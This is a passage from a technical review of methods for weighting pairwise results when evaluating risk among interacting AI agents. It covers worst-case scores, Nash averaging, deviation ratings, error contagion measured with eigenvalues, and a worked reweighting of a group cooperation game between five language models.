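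A test of chatbots by Yu and colleagues shows how different the two views can be. They graded answers to American teenagers in simulated conversations about mental health and estimated the total potential harm on each platform. For conversations about suicide attempts that had led to injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 had the same rate of inadequate answers, 12.5 per cent. The estimated total harm was about 14 times higher for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because its platform had 59 per cent of use, compared with 3 per cent for claude-sonnet-5's. Per conversation, however, the estimated harm was lower for gpt-5.6-sol (0.34 compared with 0.52), because the estimates also count how far each answer fell short. A public health agency deciding where to act first would want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. Evaluators of agent pairings can report both,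 since both require the same usage shares and failure rates.

### Hypothetical shares in published tests

No published evaluation of multi-agent risk appears to use data on real encounters to weight its pairings. The closest examples use the same mathematics with hypothetical shares. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) starts with equal numbers of three types of agent, all running on the model Kimi-K2, and calculates the population's average payoff. The formula multiplies each cell of the payoff table by the shares of the two types, as in random mixing. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the same formula to every possible mix of three personas. Both studies then increase the shares of types with above-average payoffs to see which types would survive.

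Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, also test many mixes instead of choosing one. They asked three language models to write both selfish and collectively minded strategies for games in which selfish choices harm the group. They then measured the total payoff for groups of up to 256 players at every split between the two kinds of strategy. Someone who later learned the real split could look up the matching result without running the test again.

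In a further experiment, 512 simulated users could copy the model and instructions of users who had earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low. Each strategy's share was therefore partly a result of the games, so weights taken from the starting population would have forecast poorly. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to a system once it is in use, so a fixed set of test conditions becomes outdated. Encounter rates and failure rates can both change in this way.

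How quickly usage shares respond depends on whether people notice that their agent is doing badly. Participants in Project Deal mostly did not notice. They rated the fairness of deals almost identically whether Opus or Haiku represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

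## The case for worst-case scores, game-theoretic weights or no single number

Both kinds of average let good results in some pairings offset bad results in others. That suits an insurer who pays for failures across thousands of encounters, but not a company whose agent will meet partners chosen to harm it. It can also mislead anyone dealing with errors that pass from one agent to the next. Critics of averaging have proposed several other ways to read a pairing table.

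### The worst pairing

The simplest worst-case score is the highest failure rate in the table or, for a single model, its highest rate with any partner. For models A, B and C, these highest rates are 20, 8 and 20 per cent. A looked much safer than C when every partner counted equally, but someone who can choose the partner can make A's encounters fail as often as C's.

A weighted average treats encounter rates as fixed, but a fraudster who chooses which model to run also chooses the weights. To cause the most failures, the fraudster puts all the weight on the worst pairing, so the average equals the worst-case score. In the bargaining test by Bergemann and colleagues, anyone who wanted a below-cost price from a shop running GPT-4.1 would have done best to send o3, the only buyer that got GPT-4.1 to break its limit when no good deal existed.

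Most agents probably meet ordinary partners and a few hostile ones. With usage shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and random mixing, 4.5 per cent of Model A's encounters fail. If one partner in ten were a fraudster who always ran Model C and let A open the conversation, the rate would be 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 20, or about 6 per cent. The worst-case rate of 20 per cent is the right forecast only if every partner is hostile.

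Game theorists use a broader measure called exploitability, which is how much worse an agent does against the opponent best suited to beat it than the result it could have guaranteed itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses every throw to one that always plays paper, so its exploitability is one point per throw. A program that chooses equally at random among the three moves breaks even on average against every opponent, so its exploitability is zero. Because exploitability covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has built, the highest cell in a pairing table, which covers only the agents in it, can understate what a determined adversary could achieve.

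Chance pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose every pairing has a true failure rate of 5 per cent and the evaluator runs each one 100 times. Some pairings will score above 5 per cent by chance, and the worst-case score is the highest of these results. On average, it would be 8.4 per cent with nine pairings, 11.0 per cent with 81 and 13.3 per cent with 1,024. A worst-case score therefore tends to rise as agents are added, even if no pairing is more dangerous. Rerunning the highest-scoring pairing and reporting only the new runs removes the bias for that pairing, but another may have the highest true failure rate. The pairing that fails most often also need not be the one whose failures do the most harm.

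### Nash averaging and duplicate models

Apart from chance variation, adding a copy of a model already on the roster leaves the maximum unchanged, but it can change the uniform average. Suppose an agent fails in 10 per cent of its encounters with Model D and 40 per cent of those with Model E. Its average is 25 per cent. If a copy of E joins the roster, the average rises to 30 per cent, and with a hundred copies it would be almost 40 per cent, although the agent has not changed.

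Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed a method called Nash averaging to deal with duplicates. They designed it for agents that compete to win, and it has four steps:

1. Measure how often each agent beats each of the others, and convert every win rate p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Even chances give 0, and a win rate of 99 per cent gives about 4.6. The loser's log-odds are the same number with a minus sign.
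2. Imagine two players who each choose a mix of agents, such as half of one and half of another. The payoff is the average log-odds of an agent from the first mix beating one from the second. One player's gain is always the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of mixes in which neither player can do better by changing their own. If there are several, take the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
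4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix.

In an example from the paper, three programs beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the favourite in each match wins about 99 per cent of the time. The table below shows what happens when a second copy of Paper joins, with the programs named after the moves.

| | Uniform average, three programs | Uniform average, Paper entered twice | Nash average, either roster |
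|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1.15 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | +1.15 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the uniform average, copying Paper makes Scissors look best because it has two versions of Paper to beat. Under Nash averaging, each program starts with a third of the weight. After Paper is copied, its two versions get a sixth each, so every opponent still faces Paper a third of the time and every score stays at zero. The same applies to the agent that meets D and E. If the equilibrium gave D and E half the weight each, two copies of E would get a quarter each, and the agent's score would still be 25 per cent.

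The equilibrium can also discard most of the data. If one agent is better than all the rest, it gets all the weight, and the others' scores depend only on how they do against it. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, applied the method to eight programs that play 54 Atari video games, with one player choosing programs and the other choosing the hardest games. Only four games got any weight. When they added a human and a program that acts at random, four games again got all the weight, but only one of them was among the original four. In a test of older language models on eight tasks, 86.5 per cent of the weight went to online shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and six tasks got none. With these weights, GPT-4 tied for first with GPT-3.5-turbo.

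Small changes in the results can shift the weights abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents whose results combine a rock-paper-scissors cycle with a ranking. When the ranking becomes slightly stronger, the equilibrium jumps from two agents with half the weight each to one agent with all of it. The score of one of the others falls from the equivalent of a 50 per cent chance of winning to 18 per cent. In a pairing table with 100 runs per cell, a few lucky runs could cause a jump like this.

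### When both sides can lose

Nash averaging assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, as in chess, but many failures between agents don't fit that assumption. For example, if two agents both leak confidential information, neither client benefits.

An evaluator could turn a table of failure rates into a zero-sum game in which one player picks a model to keep failures rare and the other picks its partner to make them common. For models A, B and C, with failure rates averaged over the two orders of each pairing, the second player always picks C. Each model's score is therefore its failure rate with C: 18 per cent for A, 7 per cent for B and 15 per cent for C. These scores are useful to a company that expects hostile partners, but A's partners are not ordinarily hostile.

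Games that aren't zero-sum may have several equilibria that lead to different scores. For example, two drivers who each choose a side of the road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. Keeping left is safe in the first equilibrium and disastrous in the second, and nothing in the game determines which equilibrium to use for the score.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, found a way around this choice. They start with a joint plan that gives a probability to every combination of choices, as if a referee were telling all the players what to do. For each strategy, they work out what a player would gain by ignoring the plan and always using that strategy while everyone else followed instructions:

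deviation gain = average payoff from always using the strategy − average payoff from following the plan

If no gain is positive, nobody has a reason to commit to a single strategy instead, and the plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The method finds the plan that minimizes the largest gain. That gain becomes the rating of the strategies that reach it, and the calculation then repeats for the remaining strategies.

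Suppose the drivers each score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Under the best plan, both keep left half the time and both keep right the other half. A driver who always kept left would match the other only half the time, a gain of −0.5, and the same is true of always keeping right. The two conventions therefore get equal ratings, which is correct because neither is safer in itself.

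A copied strategy has the same deviation gain as the original, so adding it doesn't change any ratings. The method works for any number of players, and in two-player zero-sum games it matches Nash averaging apart from a constant. Marris and colleagues also tested it on a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same move. Depending on which strategies filled the population, rock, paper or scissors could rank first under the uniform average, but the deviation ratings of the three stayed equal.

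To use deviation ratings for risk, an evaluator would have to decide what each agent's owner gains or loses from every outcome, which a table of failure rates doesn't record. The result would also be harder to interpret than a failure rate. A rating of −0.5 describes how good a choice is compared with following the plan, and doesn't directly measure how often people are harmed.

### A million copies of one model

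Lanctot, Larson and their co-authors see a drawback in ignoring copies of tasks: an evaluator can no longer repeat a task to mark it as important. Someone who cares twice as much about coding as about shopping, for example, may want to count coding twice. They prefer voting methods, which treat each task as a vote that ranks the agents and let the evaluator decide how much each vote counts. They do, however, want duplicating an agent not to affect the ranking.

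A pairing table blurs this distinction because every model is both an agent with its own score and part of the test for all the others. Suppose Model E runs a million deployed agents and Model D runs a thousand. Nash averaging treats E as one strategy, whose weight doesn't depend on how many agents are deployed. Under prevalence weighting, an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does with E. An agent that fails 10 per cent of the time with D and 40 per cent with E, and meets them in proportion to their numbers, will fail in almost 40 per cent of its encounters.

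Under both Nash averaging and prevalence weighting, a company cannot change the score just by listing the same model twice. Suppose D and E each account for half of the agent's encounters, and E's developer starts selling the same model under a second name. If the two names share E's existing customers equally, each gets a quarter of the encounters and the prevalence-weighted average stays at 25 per cent. It changes only if the agent starts to meet E more often. The two methods differ when one model has far more users than another. Nash averaging cannot forecast real failures in that case because it leaves out how many users each model has.

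Exact copies are rare. A developer is more likely to release several versions that behave slightly differently, and *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) warns that older definitions of protection against copies guarantee nothing once a copy contains even a little noise. Newer methods measure how different two items are and reduce the weight of near-copies in proportion to their redundancy. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) develops such weights, partly to limit the influence of coordinated accounts on online platforms. The framework requires that every item keep some weight, that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the weights, and that a new item affect only the weights of similar ones. Nash averaging violates the first two requirements.

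In the earlier example with three nearly identical models from Company X and one from Company Y, such a method would give X's three models together roughly the weight of one. The risk score would be close to the 11.5 per cent that came from weighting the companies equally. The evaluator would still have to decide how to measure the difference between two models, and models that produce similar text may fail in different ways.

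### Publishing no single number

An evaluator can avoid some of these disputes by publishing the table without a summary score. When Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to results from 18 kinds of language-model task, four models from 2024 tied for first place, each with its own strengths. They argue that when no model is best at everything, separating the leaders requires further assumptions. Readers who have only the table can choose those assumptions themselves.

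Comparing several summaries can also show which conclusions depend on the method. Lanctot and colleagues ranked the eight Atari programs with nine voting methods. The same program came first under all nine, and the other programs stayed in the same order except for A3C, which ranged from second to fifth. An evaluator could report the winner with confidence and say that A3C's place depends on the voting rule.

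The drawback is that a company still has to choose which agent to buy. Given a table with hundreds of cells, its managers will probably look at a few large numbers or take a rough average in their heads. Either way, they are choosing weights that nobody can check.

### What a score rewards

Scores also influence what developers build. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) studied win rate, which is how often users choose a model's answer over its rivals'. Users in their setup tend to choose the better answer but sometimes make mistakes, especially when two answers are close in quality. A developer with a fixed amount of effort decides how good the new model will be at each task.

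In one of their examples, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks. A new developer has 12 points of quality to divide between the tasks. The table compares an all-rounder with a specialist. The last two columns are totals over both tasks, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| New model's quality on the two tasks | Average win rate | Weighted win rate | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
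| **6 and 6** | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| **12 and 0** | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

The all-rounder has the higher win rate because it is slightly better than the existing model at everything. Users would gain more from the specialist, because they could use it for one task and the existing model for the other. Once a model wins most comparisons on a task, further improvement there hardly raises its win rate, so a developer with enough resources gets the highest win rate by spreading them until the win rate is the same on every task. With only 8 points to divide, however, the specialist would have had the higher win rate.

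Donahue and Raghavan also consider two developers making small improvements to existing models. Under win rate, both choose the same task to improve, although users would benefit most if the developers chose different ones. In both cases, the models become good at the same things without either developer copying the other.

Their proposed alternative, weighted win rate, multiplies the chance that users choose an answer by the quality of that answer. It rewards the specialist in the table, but it doesn't always help. In one example, it leads two developers to improve their models on different tasks, and users gain less than if both had worked on the same task. The weaker model improves just enough to draw users away from a better answer. The researchers prove that, with two developers, weighted win rate does worse than plain win rate only when improving one of the models on either task would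 harm users.

These results concern the quality of answers, not risk, but developers would also direct their effort according to a safety score. Suppose Model A's developer can cut either its failure rate with C from 18 to 8 per cent or its rate with B from 5 to 2 per cent. If the three partners have equal weight, the first repair lowers A's score by 3.3 points and the second by 1.0. If they are weighted by how often A meets them, with B at 30 per cent of encounters and C at 10, the first repair lowers the score by 1.0 point and the second by 0.9. If only the worst partner counts, repairing the pairing with B does not change the score.

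### Harms that spread

Every score so far treats encounters as separate events, but a single failure can cause many more if one agent accepts a false claim and repeats it to others. Epidemiologists have the same problem with infections, and they summarise it with the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that a typical case causes. An outbreak can grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

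When a population contains different groups, the typical case depends on how the infection spreads. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains that researchers then need a next-generation matrix, a table of how many people one infected person from each group infects in every group. *Characterizing the Transmission Potential of Zoonotic Infections from Minor Outbreaks* uses a two-by-two matrix of this kind for two age groups.

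The same calculation works for an error that spreads between agents. Suppose agents run on Model F or Model G, and an agent that has accepted a wrong delivery date passes it on as follows:

| New agents that accept the error | From one F agent | From one G agent |
|---|---|---|
| **F agents** | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| **G agents** | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An F agent misleads 1.4 others on average, and a G agent misleads 0.4. The uniform average is 0.9. If a fifth of all agents are F agents, the prevalence-weighted average is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.6. Both averages are below 1, which suggests that the error will die out.

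In fact the error grows. If 100 G agents are misled at the start, they mislead 20 F agents and 20 G agents, so the next round has only 40 cases. Those 40 mislead 28 F agents and 8 G agents, 36 in total. The following rounds bring about 42, 52 and 65 new cases. The error shrinks at first because it starts among G agents, which rarely pass it on, but it soon concentrates among F agents, which pass it on readily.

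After a few rounds, about 84 per cent of new cases are F agents, and that proportion stays the same while the total grows by 24 per cent each round. The growth factor of 1.24 is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a mix of cases without changing its proportions. For a two-by-two matrix with a and d on the diagonal and b and c off it, the formula is:

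largest eigenvalue = ½ × [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)]

Here that is ½ × [1.4 + √(1 + 0.16)], or 1.24. The evaluator cannot get this number by averaging with weights fixed in advance, because the spread determines how much each group counts. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* makes the general point that weighting each type of host by how common it is will usually give the wrong result if the hosts most likely to catch the infection also pass it on more.

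Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, apply this mathematics to the spread of false claims among language-model agents. Each entry in their matrix depends on how much one agent's messages expose another to the claim, how likely the second agent is to accept it, and how long the first agent repeats it before someone corrects it. A pairing test usually measures only the chance of acceptance.

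Their experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 shows why that is not enough. One agent started with a false claim, and the researchers varied how many others each agent could contact. In all three arrangements, agents that heard the claim accepted it a third of the time, so a pairing table would have shown no difference. But the first agent misled an average of 0.67 others when it had two contacts, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. The design largely determined the acceptance rate, because the agents saw stated reliability figures for each source and always followed them. In the 12 tasks that ran to the end, the claim reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two contacts and 33 per cent when each had four or five.

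In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for teams of agents that work in rounds. An error initially grows if the chance of passing it along a link, multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network of links, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it. When they fitted their main model to four team structures, the chance of passing on an error was between 37 and 92 per cent per round, while agents dropped it at a rate of 2.5 per cent or less. By the end, the error had reached between 82 and 100 per cent of agents.

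Self-pairings can greatly affect these calculations. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measures how strongly three models that evaluate answers pass on their preferences, and reports a largest eigenvalue of 1.296, where a value above 1 means that preferences grow. The strongest link between different models is only 0.163, and with three models such links can contribute at most twice that, or 0.33. At least one model's influence on itself must therefore be about 0.97 or higher, although the paper attributes the growth to influence between different models. This self-influence may partly reflect models keeping the preferences they already had. Without self-pairings, the largest eigenvalue would have been at most 0.33, and an evaluator would have concluded that preferences fade quickly.

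An eigenvalue is less useful for a workflow that runs once and stops, because an error cannot keep multiplying. The relevant measure is how much of the error reaches the final answer along each path. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined these responses in the order the agents passed on their work. Across three Qwen models, the predicted effects on the final output had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a statistical model that ignored the steps in between.

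## Whether the weighting changes the conclusion in tests of language models

People will compare models using whichever score an evaluator reports, and the weights can affect which model looks safer. In the small table of models A, B and C, A looks riskier than B if all partners have equal weight (8.3 per cent against 5.3), but slightly safer with usage shares of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and random mixing (4.5 against 4.9). A change in ranking caused only by the weights is called a reversal.

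### When a reversal is possible

Suppose models A and B meet the same partners in the same proportions. If p_k is the share of their encounters that are with partner k, the difference between their failure rates is:

A's rate − B's rate = Σ p_k × (r_Ak − r_Bk)

The weighting can change which of two models, A or B, looks safer only if A is riskier with some partners and safer with others. An evaluator can then make either model look safer by putting enough weight on the partners with which it fails less often. If A fails at least as often as B with every partner, A's weighted average failure rate can't be lower than B's, whatever the weights.

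In the small table, A is 3 percentage points safer than B when paired with A, 1 point riskier with B and 11 points riskier with C. A therefore looks safer overall only if its own copies are common enough among the partners to offset its worse results with B and C. Model C is riskier than B with all three partners, by 13, 3 and 8 points, so reweighting can never make C look safer than B.

The rule does not hold if the two models meet different mixes of partners. Suppose Model H fails 10 per cent of the time with easy partners and 30 per cent with difficult ones, while Model J fails 15 and 35 per cent of the time. H is safer with both kinds. But if nine in ten of H's partners are difficult and nine in ten of J's are easy, H fails in 28 per cent of its encounters and J in only 17 per cent. This is Simpson's paradox, and it can mislead anyone who compares two models by their overall failure rates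 in real use. An evaluator with a pairing table can avoid it by applying the same partner weights to both models.

### A group game with a shared target

The experiment by Huynh and colleagues, in which two models share six seats, is published in enough detail to check for reversals among real models. Each of the six players starts with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what each player paid. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's remaining money, with a probability the players know from the start. An equal split of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

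The researchers chose one model from each of five developers, looking for models that a company might plausibly run in large numbers. The five were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20 (Claude, Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Grok for short). The researchers tested all ten mixed pairings. In each game, one model held between one and five of the six seats and the other held the rest, and the probability of catastrophe was 10, 50 or 90 per cent. They ran ten games for every combination, giving 150 per pairing and 1,500 in total. Each model also played 60 games at the same probabilities with copies of itself in all six seats.

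The table shows the percentage of games in which the group reached the target:

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | 100 | 99 | 73 | 73 | 100 |
| **Gemini** | 99 | 100 | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| **GPT** | 73 | 91 | 78 | 10 | 95 |
| **Qwen** | 73 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 93 |
| **Grok** | 100 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 100 |

Of the 385 mixed games that missed the target, 323 included Qwen. It typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When the pool stood at 108 before the final round, so that 2 units from every player would have reached the target, Qwen contributed nothing in 92 per cent of its decisions and Gemini in 0.1 per cent. If Qwen had contributed 2 units instead of nothing in the last round, with every other move unchanged, 298 of the 323 games would have succeeded, and the failure rate over all mixed games would have been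 5.8 per cent instead of 25.7.

Whether a group can make up for the missing payment depends on the other model. Gemini almost always pays exactly its share, so it contributes nothing extra, and five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Claude tends to pay slightly more than its share, and five Claude agents with one Qwen agent succeeded in all 30. Grok pays so much that even five Qwen agents with one Grok agent succeeded in 25 of 30.

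A missed target is an imperfect measure of harm because, when the probability of catastrophe is 10 per cent, each member of a group keeps 36 units on average if nobody pays, compared with 20 if all pay an equal share. The models' success rates barely changed with this probability. The experiment also covers just one game in one language, and the mixed groups all received the same basic prompt.

### Reweighting the ten pairings

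Huynh and colleagues do not weight their pairings by real-world use. The reweighted figures below are not findings of the study, but come from applying invented usage shares to its published counts: 50 per cent for GPT, 30 for Claude, 15 for Gemini, 3 for Grok and 2 for Qwen. Each model meets the other four in proportion to these shares, with self-pairings excluded.

Claude's four partners, for example, have 70 per cent of all activity between them. Its failure rate is 26.7 per cent with GPT, 0.7 with Gemini, 27.3 with Qwen and zero with Grok, so its weighted rate is:

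(50 × 26.7 + 15 × 0.7 + 2 × 27.3 + 3 × 0) / 70 = 20.0 per cent

The same calculation for every model gives the middle column below. The last column returns to equal weights but removes Qwen from the roster.

| Failure rate | Equal weights | Hypothetical shares | Equal weights, no Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok** | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| **Claude** | 13.7% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| **Gemini** | 25.2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
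| **GPT** | 32.7% | 22.5% | 13.6% |
| **Qwen** | 53.8% | 68.5% | n/a |
| **All mixed pairings** | 25.7% | 19.2% | 6.9% |

Gemini fails almost twice as often as Claude with equal weights, but less than half as often with the hypothetical shares. The order reverses because Gemini does badly with Qwen, which has hardly any weight under those shares, while Claude does much worse than Gemini with GPT, which has the most. Including self-pairings would lower the failure rate to 14.0 per cent for Claude, 6.4 per cent for Gemini and 17.7 per cent overall, but Gemini would still look safer. Dropping Qwen from the roster also reverses the order, without any usage data.

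The other models keep their places. Grok is the safest and Qwen the riskiest in both columns that include all five models. Any two of the five have the other three as common partners, and in eight of the ten possible comparisons, the same model is riskier with all three. By the reversal condition, no weighting of the common partners can change the order in those eight comparisons, which include every comparison involving Grok or Qwen.

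Apart from Claude and Gemini, the only two models whose order could reverse are Gemini and GPT. GPT is riskier than Gemini when paired with Claude or Grok, but when paired with Qwen it missed the target in 135 of 150 games, compared with 137 for Gemini. Two games are far too few to show a real difference. Even if they did, GPT would look safer than Gemini only if nearly all partners ran on Qwen.

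Counting games between copies of the same model could reverse one more ranking. GPT fails in 22 per cent of games with its own copies, while Claude fails in 27 per cent of games with GPT. If almost every partner ran on GPT, Claude would look riskier than GPT, although it is the safer of the two with Gemini, Qwen and Grok. This difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

### The break-even point

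For Claude and Gemini, an evaluator can work out how common Qwen would have to be for the order to change. Let g be the share of partners that run on GPT and q the share that run on Qwen. Gemini's failure rate is 18 points lower than Claude's with GPT and 64 points higher with Qwen. Neither model ever failed with Grok, and the result of their games with each other is the same for both. With a common pool of partners, the difference is therefore:

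Gemini's rate − Claude's rate = 64 × q − 18 × g

Gemini looks riskier only if agents meet Qwen more than 0.28 times as often as GPT (q/g > 18/64). This ratio is 1 under equal weights, which makes Gemini look riskier, and 0.04 under the hypothetical shares, which does not. With 150 games per pairing, chance alone leaves the break-even ratio uncertain, between about 0.15 and 0.42.

A rough estimate of the ratio of Qwen to GPT may be enough. An evaluator who knew only that Qwen was less than a tenth as common as GPT would have good reason to call Gemini safer, as long as the two models in each group divided the seats as they did in the experiment. The shares of Claude, Gemini and Grok would hardly matter.

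The result doesn't depend much on how the evaluator measures failure either. If the evaluator counts only the games in which the probability of catastrophe was 90 per cent, when missing the target is clearly bad, the break-even ratio is 0.24. The evaluator could also measure the money that agents can expect to keep in these games, averaged over the five ways of dividing the seats. By that measure, Gemini agents keep 4.3 units more than Claude agents when the other model is GPT, and 11.1 units less when it is Qwen. If those were the only two partners, the break-even ratio would be 0.39.

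Measuring money instead of missed targets does change the picture for Grok, which reaches the target by overpaying. With a 90 per cent probability of catastrophe, the two models can expect to keep:

| Units kept per agent | With Claude | With GPT | With Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 20.3 | 19.6 | 3.8 |
| **Grok** | 9.7 | 7.3 | 7.7 |

If failure means missing the target, Grok is never riskier than Gemini. If the measure is money kept, Gemini does much better than Grok when paired with Claude or GPT but worse when paired with Qwen, so the weighting could change which of the two ranks as riskier. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as harm before checking whether the weights matter.

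The failure rates may also be less stable than the weights. The basic prompt included two hints that the target worked out at 2 units per player per round. When Huynh and colleagues deleted these hints and gave all six seats to Qwen, its average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and its groups began to reach the target. They did not repeat the mixed games with this prompt. Qwen is the only partner with which Gemini looks riskier than Claude, and if Qwen paid as much in mixed groups, that difference might disappear along with most of Gemini's failures with Qwen.

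### Who holds the seats

Each pairing's success rate in the group game is itself an average that gives equal weight to all five ways of dividing the six seats between the two models. For Claude and Qwen, the success rate is 23 per cent with one Claude agent and rises to 70, 77, 93 and 100 per cent with two, three, four and five. The equal-weight average of 73 per cent is accurate only if all five splits are equally common.

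If agents join groups at random, the splits depend on how common each model is. Suppose a large population contains only Claude and Qwen agents, and Claude's share is s. The chance that a group of six includes exactly k Claude agents follows the binomial formula:

chance of k Claude agents = C(6, k) × s^k × (1 − s)^(6 − k)

Here C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the six seats Claude fills. If Claude makes up 20 per cent of the population, 53 per cent of mixed groups have only one Claude agent and 33 per cent have two. The success rate of mixed groups is then about 46 per cent. If Claude makes up 80 per cent, most mixed groups have four or five Claude agents, and the success rate is about 94 per cent. Including the groups in which all six agents run on the same model changes the success rates to 34 and 96 per cent.

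How the seats are divided also changes the break-even point between Claude and Gemini. The table shows how often groups fail when Claude or Gemini shares the seats with GPT or Qwen. Each rate comes from 30 games.

| Seats held by Claude or Gemini | Claude with GPT | Gemini with GPT | Claude with Qwen | Gemini with Qwen | Break-even ratio, Qwen to GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 47% | 10% | 77% | 100% | 1.57 |
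| **2** | 40% | 13% | 30% | 100% | 0.38 |
| **3** | 27% | 7% | 23% | 93% | 0.29 |
| **4** | 17% | 13% | 7% | 100% | 0.04 |
| **5** | 3% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0.05 |

When Claude or Gemini is alone among five agents on another model, Gemini looks riskier only if Qwen is more than one and a half times as common as GPT. When it holds four or five seats, Gemini looks riskier even if Qwen is very rare. The ratios in the last two rows are rough because they depend on a difference of a single game with GPT, but the overall trend is large. A company adding one agent to other firms' groups could reasonably prefer Gemini, while a company filling most of the seats could prefer Claude, even if both expected to meet Qwen and GPT in the same proportions, across a wide range of proportions.

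Rare models also matter more in larger groups. A model that makes up 2 per cent of agents appears in about 4 per cent of random pairs but about 11 per cent of random groups of six. In a population that is 98 per cent Gemini and 2 per cent Qwen, about 7 per cent of groups would miss the target, although groups made up only of Gemini agents never miss it.

A pairing table cannot fully describe groups that contain three or more different models. With the hypothetical shares for the five models, about two-thirds of random groups of six would be like this, and the experiment tested none of them. The reweighted rates above therefore apply only if each group contains exactly two models.

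### When users copy successful models

Huynh and colleagues also used their results to simulate which model would spread if users copied others who earned more. In each step, one agent compares its average earnings with another's, and the more the other earns relative to it, the more likely it is to switch to the other's model. New models enter so rarely that all agents almost always use the same one, and the simulation measures the share of time that each of the five models is the one in use.

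Which model does best can depend on the size of the population. When the probability of catastrophe is 90 per cent and the population is a single group of six, Qwen is the most common outcome, occurring 47 per cent of the time. When 30 agents form random groups of six, Gemini is the outcome practically all of the time. The most common outcome also changes from Qwen to Gemini when the probability of catastrophe is 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, Qwen does best in both populations.

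The reason is that everyone in a group faces the same pool and the same risk, so whoever pays less always earns more than the others in that group. At a 90 per cent probability of catastrophe, one Qwen agent among five Gemini agents can expect 9.5 units, while each Gemini agent can expect 9.2. Both are far below the 20 units that everyone earns in an all-Gemini group. If these six are the whole population, the comparison still favours Qwen. In a population of 30 with one Qwen agent, however, most Gemini agents are in groups without it and earn 20 units. A Gemini agent has a 5 in 29 chance of being in Qwen's group, so its average is:

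(24/29) × 20 + (5/29) × 9.2 = 18.1 units

Gemini now earns almost twice as much as Qwen, and imitation favours Gemini. The switch happens with only seven agents when the probability of catastrophe is 90 per cent, and with eight when it is 50 per cent.

The two populations fail at very different rates. At a 90 per cent probability of catastrophe, groups reach the target 47 per cent of the time under imitation in the single group and 100 per cent of the time in the population of 30. A model picked at random from the five and grouped with its own copies would reach it 76 per cent of the time. Current usage shares would not be enough to forecast which outcome will occur, because the outcome also depends on whose earnings users can see.

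Which model wins depends on some of the simulation's assumptions. When higher earnings have only a weak influence on switching, no model accounts for more than 34 per cent of the time in the single group. Removing a model can also change the winner. Without Qwen, GPT wins in the single group at all three probabilities of catastrophe, and without Gemini, GPT wins in the larger population when that probability is 50 or 90 per cent.

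### Tests in which the order holds

Reversals do not appear in every comparison of language models. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had models write programs to play the cooperative card game Hanabi with unfamiliar partners. Each model had up to two hours to write and improve a program, which it could test only with copies of itself. The researchers then paired the finished programs with bots trained on records of human games and with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows signalling conventions that human players have agreed on.

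The table shows the average scores of seven models when the researchers did not explain the conventions to them. The scores measure cooperation rather than harm, so higher is better.

| | With bots trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 18.6 | 12.4 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 15.5 | 7.4 |
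| **GPT-5.5** | 13.7 | 7.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 11.1 | 6.0 |
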